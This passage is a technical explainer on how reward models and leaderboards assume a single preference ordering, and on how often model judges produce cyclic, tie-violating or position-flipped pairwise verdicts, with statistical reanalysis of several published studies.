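# Intransitivity and framing sensitivity in pairwise preference judgements of AI outputs

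## Why do reward models and leaderboards assume a single preference ordering?

In a pairwise comparison of AI outputs, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they are equal. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two answers that would make a typical pair. A user asks how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other gives similar advice at several times the length, with headings, numbered steps for tonight and a list of daily habits. Reasonable people could pick either. The judge may also be a language model, called a model judge.

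Pairwise comparisons are popular because they are easy for judges to make. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses them instead of marks out of ten because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow a consistent marking scheme.

Developers use the verdicts in two main ways, the first of which is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, collects comparisons of its answers, and uses them to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a single number. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher numbers.

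Pairwise preferences are also used to rank models. On Arena, a public website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before seeing their names. Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. By mid-2026 the total had passed 82 million, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

Reward models and leaderboards both turn pairwise judgements into one score per item. A reward model scores individual answers to a prompt, while a leaderboard scores whole AI systems, averaged over whatever people happened to ask. Because numbers can always be ranked, giving each item a single score imposes a single ordering before anyone has checked whether the judges' preferences follow one.

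### Verdicts that fit an ordering and verdicts that do not

Suppose a judge compares three answers to the sleep question. A is short, B is long and formatted, and C is a warm, sympathetic paragraph. The judge's preferences are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. If the judge instead prefers C to A, the three preferences form a *cycle*, and no ranking can satisfy all of them. Even a careful judge might produce a cycle by preferring A to B for brevity, B to C for content, and C to A for kindness.

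Ties can also be inconsistent. In a *tie violation*, a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, yet finds C clearly better than A. This might happen with three drafts of the same answer, each one sentence longer than the last.

Two other kinds of inconsistency can appear with a single pair of answers. In a *position flip*, the verdict changes when the two answers swap places, e.g. the judge picks whichever answer is on the left. *Framing sensitivity* means the verdict changes with the wording, format or context of the question while the answers stay the same. For example, a judge might choose the short answer when asked which is better and again when asked which is worse.

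### The Bradley-Terry model

Real verdicts vary, so the statistics deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item one score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the 1920s for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

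The Bradley-Terry model is appealing partly because it needs few parameters. Fifty chatbots form 1,225 possible pairs, each with its own win rate to estimate. The model determines all 1,225 win rates from 49 score differences, and it can predict the result for two chatbots that were never compared directly.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Lambert derives the standard training loss directly from the formula. For each comparison, with r_chosen the score of the winning answer and r_rejected that of the loser, it is

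loss = -log(1/(1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected))))

i.e. the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the verdict the judge actually reached. If the winner already scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. With equal scores it is 0.69, and if the winner scores 2 points lower it is 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has the wrong way round. Where judges compare the same two answers many times and choose A in 70% of cases, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, which is the gap at which the formula returns 70%.

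Direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It still assumes a single preference ordering because it substitutes its own implicit reward into the same formula, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

### Leaderboard scores and the Elo scale

Arena fits its scores by minimising the same kind of loss over its votes, with weights to correct for some pairs meeting more often than others. It runs all its leaderboards on an open-source package that it released for this purpose when the company was called LMArena. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers grounded in scientific literature, uses the same method. The basic formula has no outcome for a tie, so both projects count a tie as half a win for each side.

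Leaderboards usually present the result on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. There the formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The two formulas differ only in units. One point of Bradley-Terry score equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points, the same constant that appears as the scale parameter in Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. (Some descriptions, including one by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, speak of multiplying scores by 400 and adding 1,000. That matches the chess scale only for scores in powers of ten, whereas the formula above uses the natural exponential.)

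The word "Elo" also names a procedure, and here the difference matters more. Online Elo updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result - predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. Suppose K = 32 and two models start at 1,000 points each. If the first wins, they move to 1,016 and 984. If the second then wins the rematch, it gains a little over 17 points because its win was slightly unexpected. It now leads by about 3 points, although each model has won once. A Bradley-Terry fit to both games at once would rate them equal.

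Chess ratings deliberately favour recent games because players improve and decline, but most language models stay fixed once released. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS, which launched the site, reports that the early online ratings varied considerably. LMSYS first worked around this by averaging over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit of the full history. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the online score never settles, while the fit to all the data converges on the true scores, if such scores exist.

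### What the model takes for granted

That proviso includes the assumption that each item has one score, which applies in every comparison. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) points out that this leaves no room for an effect specific to one pair, such as a team whose style troubles one particular opponent. The same would be true of a chatbot that does well against verbose rivals and badly against terse ones. The score must also stay constant over time, which is why LMSYS began to list dated versions of commercial models separately. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version.

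A single preference ordering also assumes that votes don't depend on context or the order in which answers are shown. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the resulting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each effect to the fit. This is a sensible way to correct an average bias that someone has noticed and can label in the data, but it doesn't correct biases that nobody has looked for.

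Finally, the basic Bradley-Terry model assumes that verdicts are independent given the scores, and it counts every vote equally. But a hundred votes from one person carry less information than one vote each from a hundred people, and a model judge with a fixed bias will repeat it on every prompt. The model also pools judges with different tastes into one score per item, as if their disagreements were only random noise.

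Chiang and colleagues do not claim that the formula is literally true of chatbot votes, and they use error bars that remain valid in large samples even if it is false. But those error bars show how uncertain the best-fitting scores are, and are not evidence that the votes reflect a single ordering.

### The third win rate

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a model that gives each item a single score also determines how often A should beat C. Anyone with enough data can check that prediction.

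The easiest way to see this is through odds. A 70% win rate means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Score gaps add along a chain, so odds multiply: 2.33 × 2.33 is about 5.44. Odds of 5.44 to 1 are a win rate of 5.44/6.44, or about 84.5%. Spearing and colleagues give the general formula, with p the rate at which A beats B and q the rate at which B beats C:

P(A beats C) = pq/(1 + 2pq - p - q)

Here the probability that A beats C is 0.49/0.58, again 84.5%. A leads B by 147 Elo points and B leads C by 147, so A must lead C by 294. The answer would be the same if A and C had been compared through some other item D instead of B.

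Most people would probably call preferences coherent even if the rate were not exactly 84.5%, and the literature on choice has looser conditions. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines *weak stochastic transitivity* as the condition that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. This is just enough for the majority verdicts to form a ranking, possibly with ties. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires, under the same conditions, that the rate at which A beats C be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates.

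With both of the first two rates at 70%, different results for A against C would mean the following.

| A beats C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails |

Any model that places items on a single line and lets the win rate rise with the distance between them implies the strong form. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, explains that if B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from either one to B. Bradley-Terry also assumes a particular curve for turning distance into probability. The older Thurstone model uses the normal curve instead and would put the third rate at about 85.3%. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually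 fit data almost equally well, so a small departure from 84.5% may reflect the choice of curve more than the judges' behaviour.

The strong form also has a statistical advantage. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that under strong stochastic transitivity the error in estimated win rates shrinks as the number of items grows, while the weak form, which guarantees only that a ranking exists, does not permit meaningful estimates.

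The formula allows for noisy verdicts, with C beating A about 15% of the time. It also allows for cycles. If judges compare each of the three pairs once, at the rates above, about 15% of such triples will be cyclic by chance. Hamilton and colleagues show that under Bradley-Terry the two possible directions of a cycle are equally likely, so A over B over C over A should occur as often as its reverse.

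Chance can explain a departure from a Bradley-Terry model's predictions in a small sample, but not one that persists as the data grow. Suppose it is well established that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The model then predicts that A will win about 17 of 20 comparisons with C, and 15 wins would be within ordinary chance variation. In 2,000 comparisons it predicts about 1,690 wins, with a standard deviation of 16, so chance could not plausibly explain 1,500 wins, even though the observed rate is also 75%. The ranking A, B, C would still hold, because 75% satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and only the model's logistic curve would be wrong. If A instead beat C in a stable 40% of comparisons, no ranking would agree with all three majorities, but a Bradley-Terry fit would still assign each item a single score.

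## How is inconsistency measured, and how much of it would chance produce?

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the share of triples that form a cycle. Suppose a judge compares every pair among n answers once and always picks a winner. Then

cycle share = cyclic triples / (n(n - 1)(n - 2)/6)

where the denominator is the number of ways to choose three answers, e.g. 56 for a set of eight. Win totals are enough to count the cycles. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats both of the others, so an answer with s wins comes top in s(s - 1)/2 triples. Add these up over all the answers, and the remaining triples must be cyclic.

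Tossing a coin for every pair gives cycles in 25% of triples. The three verdicts in a triple can come out in eight equally likely ways, and two of those are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A cycle share of 20% is therefore close to what guessing would produce.

Some papers instead report the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

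coefficient = 1 - cyclic triples / largest possible number of cyclic triples

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that with many answers, Kendall's coefficient of consistency approaches 1 minus four times the cycle share, the proportion of three-answer groups in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same value means something different in small sets, because the coefficient expected by chance depends on the number of answers. If a coin toss decides each comparison, the coefficient averages 0.75 with three answers, 0.3 with eight and 0.09 with thirty.

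An average also doesn't show how cycles are distributed across documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had model judges compare eight summaries of each document. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a single cycle is 1/56 of the triples, or 1.8%. An average of 1.8% could mean one cycle in every document, or none in most documents and many in a few. They therefore also report the percentage of documents with at least one cycle, which is never lower than the average.

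A low cycle share also doesn't prove that a judge is good. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a random ranking on each run and answers every question from it. The method never produces a cycle, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated.

### Cycles from a judge that fits Bradley-Terry

Coin tossing is a crude baseline because real answers differ in quality. Suppose that A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores with equal gaps between neighbours. Let p be the rate at which A beats B and B beats C, and let t be the rate at which A beats C. With one independent verdict per pair,

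P(cycle) = p × p × (1 - t) + (1 - p) × (1 - p) × t

The first term is the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the second is the chance of the reverse cycle. With gaps of 0.5, p is 62.2% and t is 73.1%. Each term is then 10.4%, so the total chance of a cycle is 20.8%.

| Gap between neighbours | A beats B, B beats C | A beats C | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
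| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 2.8% |

A gap of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points. Even with that gap, a judge whose choices exactly follow the model's probabilities produces nearly as many cycles as one that chooses by coin flip.

The share of triples that form cycles drops in a longer list because many triples contain answers that are far apart. For eight answers spaced 0.5 apart, the same formula gives an average of about 6 cycles in 56 triples, or 11%. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if the spacing stays fixed, the share falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of items.

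They then had three small language models compare homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, and found roughly the same cycle share at every set size. They conclude that the models' noise does not depend on distance in the way Bradley-Terry requires, but I don't think this follows.

They varied the set size by drawing random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever produced the verdicts. The share falls in their theoretical model only because each new item extends the range of scores. A proper baseline therefore needs the actual gaps between scores. A researcher can get these by fitting the scores, and can then apply the formula to each triple.

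Chance also produces position flips. A judge with no position bias that picks A with probability p gives conflicting verdicts in 2p(1 - p) of cases, which is 50% for equal answers, 47% at a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.5 and 21% at a gap of 2. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that reversing a verdict changes its log-likelihood under Bradley-Terry by exactly the score gap. A flip is therefore weak evidence of error when the scores are close, and becomes strong evidence as the gap widens.

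### Ties and swapped orders

If a judge can call ties, the three pairs among outputs A, B and C have 27 possible sets of verdicts, of which 13 fit a ranking with ties and 14 do not. Only two of those 14 are cycles. Six are tie violations, with two ties and one win. The other six, which Brocai and Becker call mixed, have one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, count all of these together. (Two entries in their printed list of 14 are in fact consistent, apparently through misprints.) They take three chatbots' answers to each instruction in a test set and calculate

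percentage of non-transitive cases = instructions with an inconsistent triple / all instructions

For each pair, they average the judge's probability of preferring A over both presentation orders, and treat anything from 47.5% to 52.5% as a tie. Removing this tie band sharply lowers the measured inconsistency rate. Across four sets of three chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell from 4.0–8.5% to 0.25–2.9%, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 21–23% to 0.25–2.0%. GPT-3.5-Turbo is much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo with the band, but has the lower rate on two of the four sets without it.

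The non-transitivity ratio of Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, also includes ties but has a different denominator:

non-transitivity ratio = sets of k answers with at least one inconsistent triple / all sets of k answers

They use k = 4 and k = 5. A set of four contains four triples, so a ratio of 15% could mean that anywhere from 3.75% to 15% of triples are inconsistent. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent without ties, but all four can be with them, so the upper end is possible only with ties. If coin tosses decided every comparison, with no ties, 25% of triples would be cyclic, but 62.5% of sets of four and 88% of sets of five would contain a cycle.

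Judging each pair in both orders can produce ties even when the judge always picks a winner. In Wang and colleagues' baseline, a pair is a tie if the two verdicts differ, and Brocai and Becker treat flips the same way. The table below shows the effect of this rule on four imaginary judges who never declare a tie. The first column assumes one verdict per pair, with the order chosen at random.

| Judge | Cycles, one verdict per pair | Cycles, both orders | All inconsistent triples, both orders |
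|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 3.1% | 59% |
| Always picks the left answer | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 0.5 | 21% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Bradley-Terry, gaps of 2 | 2.8% | 0.04% | 8.2% |

The coin-tossing judge contradicts itself on half of all pairs. Those pairs become ties, which removes most cycles and creates many tie violations. The judge that always picks the left answer ties every pair, so it appears perfectly consistent even though it ignores the answers. A published rate of 3% could therefore come from a good judge or from a coin, depending on the rule. Brocai and Becker's judges had cycle rates of zero to one decimal place but tie violations in up to 29% of triples, which is less surprising given the table.

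### The two SAGE measures

SAGE, a benchmark from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, keeps the two orders separate. The judge compares six answers to each question, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts. Pair instability is

pair instability = pairs whose two verdicts conflict / 15

where a tie in one order and a win in the other also counts as a conflict. Position bias and random noise both raise this number, and it cannot tell them apart.

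The other measure, order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Feng and colleagues present it as a test of global coherence, including transitivity. But in any ranking, if A is above B then B is below A, so the two verdicts on a pair must agree. Where they conflict, at least one has to change. Each pair has its own two verdicts, so these changes add up:

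order violation ≥ number of conflicting pairs = 15 × pair instability

The same inequality holds for averages over questions. On SAGE's easier set, Gemini-2.5-Pro has a pair instability of 0.072, so its order violation must be at least 1.08, and the reported value is 1.091. On the harder set, the minimum is 3.75 and the reported value is 4.079. Across all 13 models and both sets, the minimum is about 89% to 99% of the reported order violation.

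Order violation is therefore mostly a second count of flips. A cycle among three pairs that never flip adds only 2, because breaking it means changing both verdicts on one pair. Subtracting the minimum gives a better measure of other inconsistency, but it can still miss cycles. If a judge picks a different winner in each order, a ranking can put either answer first at the same cost, which may be enough to break a cycle.

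### Measures that use win rates

Counting verdicts ignores how strong each preference is. Xu and colleagues' soft deviation uses the judge's probabilities instead. Let L_AB be the log-odds that A beats B, i.e. ln(P(A beats B)/P(B beats A)). Under Bradley-Terry this is the difference in scores, so the other two pairs imply

predicted P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(L_AC - L_BC)))

(The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign.) The measure makes this prediction for each pair in turn and averages the discrepancies:

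soft deviation = (JS_AB + JS_BC + JS_AC)/3

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities. For probabilities x and y, it equals H((x + y)/2) - (H(x) + H(y))/2, where H(x) = -x ln(x) - (1 - x) ln(1 - x). It is zero when x and y are equal.

*The Network HHD* (2020) proves that win rates fit Bradley-Terry if and only if the log-odds around every cycle sum to zero. Soft deviation therefore measures how far win rates depart from Bradley-Terry, a stricter condition than transitivity. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo had an average win rate of 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had one of 68% against Claude-3-Opus. Bradley-Terry predicts a rate of 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude-3-Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. Xu and colleagues call this a subtle violation of transitivity, although the rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

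The problem is worse for confident judges. Suppose a judge is 99% sure that A beats B, that B beats C and that A beats C. The log-odds for A against C and B against C are equal, so the formula gives A only a 50% chance of beating B. The soft deviation is about 0.13, or 0.19 with logarithms to base 2. Xu and colleagues' averages for GPT-4-Turbo range from 0.11 to 0.14, so a perfectly transitive judge could produce values of that size.

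Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, avoid committing to the logistic curve by measuring departures from strong stochastic transitivity. They order the items by Borda score, their average win rate against all the others, and label each triple so that A is highest and C lowest. Then

mean deficit = average over triples of max(0, max(P(A beats B), P(B beats C)) - P(A beats C))

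If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, the deficit is zero when A beats C 75% of the time, 10 points when the rate is 60%, and 30 points when it is 40%. Only the last case is a cycle of majority preferences, so the same mean deficit could come from a few cycles or from many milder shortfalls. Sampling error also inflates the measure because only shortfalls count. Even if every true rate were 50%, ten verdicts per pair would show some deficits. Chawla and colleagues therefore compare the deficit with the deficit in data simulated from a single noisy ordering.

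### Telling noise from structure

Testing whether a cycle is stable requires more than one verdict per pair. A judge that picks A over B, B over C and C over A might be guessing among three equally good answers, or it might make the same choices every time.

If the cycle does come back, its direction is informative, because Bradley-Terry makes both directions equally likely. To prove this, write w_A for exp(r_A), and likewise for B and C. With independent verdicts,

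P(A over B over C over A) = w_A/(w_A + w_B) × w_B/(w_B + w_C) × w_C/(w_C + w_A)

P(C over B over A over C) = w_C/(w_B + w_C) × w_B/(w_A + w_B) × w_A/(w_C + w_A)

Both numerators multiply out to w_A × w_B × w_C and the denominators are the same, so the two fractions are equal whatever the scores. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, conversely, requiring this equality for every triple leads back to the Bradley-Terry model.

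If a judge compares the same triple many times and produces ten cycles, all ten would run in the same direction by chance only 1 time in 512. The probability of a cycle in a given direction is at most 1/8 per round, which occurs when the three answers are equal, so the chance of seeing one particular cycle in all of five rounds is at most 1 in 32,768. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) similarly proves that, for cycles of any length, the probability of purely one-directional outcomes shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate.

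These odds apply to a triple chosen in advance. Among eight equally good answers, an average of 1.75 of the 56 triples will show the same cycle in two consecutive rounds by chance, so anyone who searches for repeated cycles can expect to find some.

A one-directional cycle is also evidence against Bradley-Terry, but not necessarily against a ranking. A judge might be unable to tell A from B or B from C, but always see that A is better than C. If the judge has to pick a winner each time, a quarter of rounds will produce a cycle, always C over B over A over C. Yet the underlying rates of 50%, 50% and 100% satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A cycle rules out any ranking only if each of its three preferences holds in a majority of repeated verdicts.

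Cycle counts are a weak test of fit even with plenty of data. In simulations, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) found that Kendall and Babington Smith's test had limited power, while a test that pooled information across all comparisons did substantially better. Error bars are also hard to calculate because triples share pairs. With eight outputs, for example, 56 triples come from only 28 verdicts. In *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) show that the random variation in the number of cycles takes one of three forms, depending on the win rates, and provide confidence intervals that work for all three in large samples.

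With a model judge, it also matters how the question is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures run-to-run noise by asking exactly the same question N times:

flip rate = 1 - (count of the most common verdict)/N

A judge that tosses a coin has a flip rate near 50%, while the rate is zero for a judge that always picks the left answer and for any model with its randomness switched off, even on a pair it can barely tell apart. Repeating identical comparisons with such a model would reproduce the same cycle every time, without showing that the cycle reflects anything about the answers. Chawla and colleagues sample each pair repeatedly under four wordings and both orders. Pooling these verdicts could create cycles if each wording led to a different ranking, so they also recalculate the deficit separately for every combination of wording and order.

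## How often do model judges give cyclic verdicts?

Strict cycles make up a few percent of triples or less in most published tests, compared with 25% for a judge that chooses at random. Larger figures, up to 67%, come from studies that also count inconsistent ties, or that count every set of answers with at least one inconsistency.

### Judges that have to pick a winner

Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on 30 articles, each with eight machine-written summaries. The judges compared the summaries separately for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and had to answer A or B. The table gives the results for coherence. Its fourth column shows how many articles would contain a cycle if the same number of cycles were distributed randomly across the articles.

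| Judge | Cyclic triples | Articles with a cycle | Expected if cycles fell at random | Worst article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33% | 36% | 2 of 56 triples |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 54% | 4 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50% | 71% | 8 of 56 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 90% | 17 of 56 |

Gupta and Kumar argue that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages, because a third to a half of the articles contain a cycle. Much of this contrast arises because each article has 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.45 cycles per article. Scattered at random, those cycles would put at least one in 36% of articles, compared with the 33% found for Llama.

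The other judges' cycles were more concentrated than that. Mistral produced about 69 cycles in 1,680 triples, and 17 of them came from one article. Random verdicts would average 14 cycles on that article, so Mistral's verdicts on it were no more consistent than random ones. Some clustering is unavoidable because triples share pairs. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that single verdict creates six cycles, one with each summary in between.

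On the other three criteria, the four judges had cycles in 1.1% to 3.6% of triples, and up to 67% of articles contained at least one cycle. The average rates are no higher than noise could produce. A judge that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and gave one verdict per pair would produce cycles in 3.3% of triples if neighbouring summaries were 1 point apart, and in 1.1% if they were 1.5 points apart. Most of the observed rates fall in that range.

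Gupta and Kumar's cycle rates vary more by judge than by criterion, although they conclude that the criterion matters more. Averaged over the four criteria, the judges' rates range from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral, while the criteria's rates, averaged over the judges, range only from 2.1% to 2.9%.

Their 40,320 calls are just enough to judge each pair three times in a single order, so position bias could have raised or lowered the cycle rates. A judge that always picks the left summary produces a perfect ranking if the summaries always appear in the same sequence, but if the order varies at random, it produces as many cycles as choosing by coin flip.

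Rates for longer answers appear much higher. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, built a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, mainly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They asked each model judge about each pair three times and took the majority verdict. The transitivity violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

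These percentages probably have a smaller denominator than Gupta and Kumar's. Jahan and colleagues start with A against B and B against C. If B wins both, they class the triple as not testable, because no third verdict could complete a cycle. The same is true if B loses both. If the rates leave out all such triples, a coin would score 50% instead of 25%. A consistent triple then counts only when B is the middle answer, which happens a third of the time if the labels are random. With c as the cyclic share of all triples,

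violation rate = c/(c + (1 - c)/3)

Solving for c gives about 1.6% for GPT-4o, 4.4% for Llama 4 Scout and 5.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are much closer to the rates for summaries. The paper doesn't report the number of triples, so it's hard to say how precise these figures are.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses another unit, the share of samples that contain a cycle, and reports rates of up to 6.7% even for state-of-the-art judges. This unit resembles Gupta and Kumar's share of articles, and the share of triples that are cyclic cannot be higher.

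### Most inconsistent triples involve a tie

Judging each pair in both orders turns many doubtful verdicts into ties, which then account for most of the inconsistency. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band from their results on AlpacaEval, a test set of 805 instructions for chatbots, most of the inconsistency in GPT-4-Turbo's and GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts disappeared.

Brocai and Becker found no strict cycles when six small judges compared 200 school reading passages for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. People wrote all of these texts, so the results may not apply to AI outputs. With flips counted as ties, 3.6% to 29.3% of triples were tie violations, and up to 4.9% were mixed violations, which contain a single tie.

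Gemma-3-4B had the two highest rates of inconsistent triples, 27.2% and 29.3%. It kept its verdict after the outputs swapped positions on only 22% of the passage pairs and 34% of the essay pairs. No other judge's rate of inconsistent triples exceeded 13.8%. Across judges and corpora, the rate of inconsistent triples had a correlation of 0.93 with the rate of position flips.

The absence of cycles is weaker evidence than it seems. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 243 triples of passages and 225 triples of essays. A judge with a true cycle rate of 1.3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no cycles in 225 triples.

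Wang and colleagues report high figures because they count whole sets of four or five answers and include ties. Their questions come from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two chatbot benchmarks.

| Judge | Sets of four with a violation | Sets of five with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 54.7% |
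| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.6% | 64.0% |

For GPT-4o, the figure for sets of four implies that 2.9% to 11.7% of triples were inconsistent. That range includes the 4.0% to 8.5% that Xu and colleagues reported for GPT-4-Turbo. According to Brocai and Becker, ties account for 85% to 90% of the violations that Wang and colleagues reported.

### What is left of SAGE's order violation

SAGE appears to show much more inconsistency. Feng and colleagues gave thirteen judges 650 questions with six answers each. The answers in the easy set come from six models of clearly different ability, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest order violation on both sets, at 1.09 of 30 verdicts per question (easy) and 4.08 (hard). GPT-5-Chat had 2.16 and 6.70.

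Position flips account for nearly all of this. The table shows what remains for five of the judges on the hard set after subtracting the minimum that flips alone require, which is 15 times the pair instability.

| Judge | Order violation | Minimum from flips | Remainder | Questions with a steady inconsistent triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 | at most 16% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 | at most 8% |
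| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.69 | 6.96 | 0.73 | at most 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 | at most 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 | at most 14% |

In a steady inconsistent triple, all three verdicts stay the same when the order of the outputs is swapped, yet no ranking fits them. Each question with such a triple adds at least 2 to the total remainder, so with an average remainder of 0.33 per question, at most about one question in six can contain one. On the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average remainder is about 0.01, so fewer than 1% of questions can contain one.

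The limits don't cover cycles that include flipped pairs, so the remainder is a poor way to rank judges. GPT-5-Chat has a smaller remainder than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also gave conflicting verdicts on 44% of pairs, compared with Gemini's 25%. If flips were independent across pairs, about 18% of GPT-5-Chat's triples would contain no flipped pairs, compared with 42% of Gemini's, so GPT-5-Chat had far fewer chances to show a steady cycle.

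### Similar answers produce more cycles

Xu and colleagues chose their four sets of chatbots so that the gaps in quality would vary. The win rates below are against AlpacaEval's standard opponent, and the last two columns show how often GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent.

| Chatbots (AlpacaEval win rate) | Inconsistent, with ties | Inconsistent, without the tie band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 0.25% |
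| Yi-34B (30%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Mistral-7B (15%) | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o (51%), Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%) | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B (27%), Claude 3 Sonnet (26%), GPT-4 (22%) | 8.5% | 2.9% |

Without the tie band, inconsistency is more than ten times as common among the three similar chatbots as among the three that are far apart. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they examined every triple of 20 chatbots. The exception was the judge GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose inconsistency rate with ties stayed between 21% and 23% however far apart the chatbots were, probably because position affected at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions.

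SAGE's results support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's order violation nearly quadrupled from the easy set to the hard set, and its remainder rose from about 0.01 to 0.33, so flips were not the only problem that got worse. Gupta and Kumar's judges had their highest average cycle rate on fluency, where the machine-written summaries hardly differ.

A noisy judge that follows Bradley-Terry would also produce more cycles among close pairs, so this pattern is not evidence against a single ordering. The cycles still matter in practice because training often compares several answers from the same model, and Feng and colleagues built the hard set to imitate that situation.

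### Stronger judges are usually more consistent

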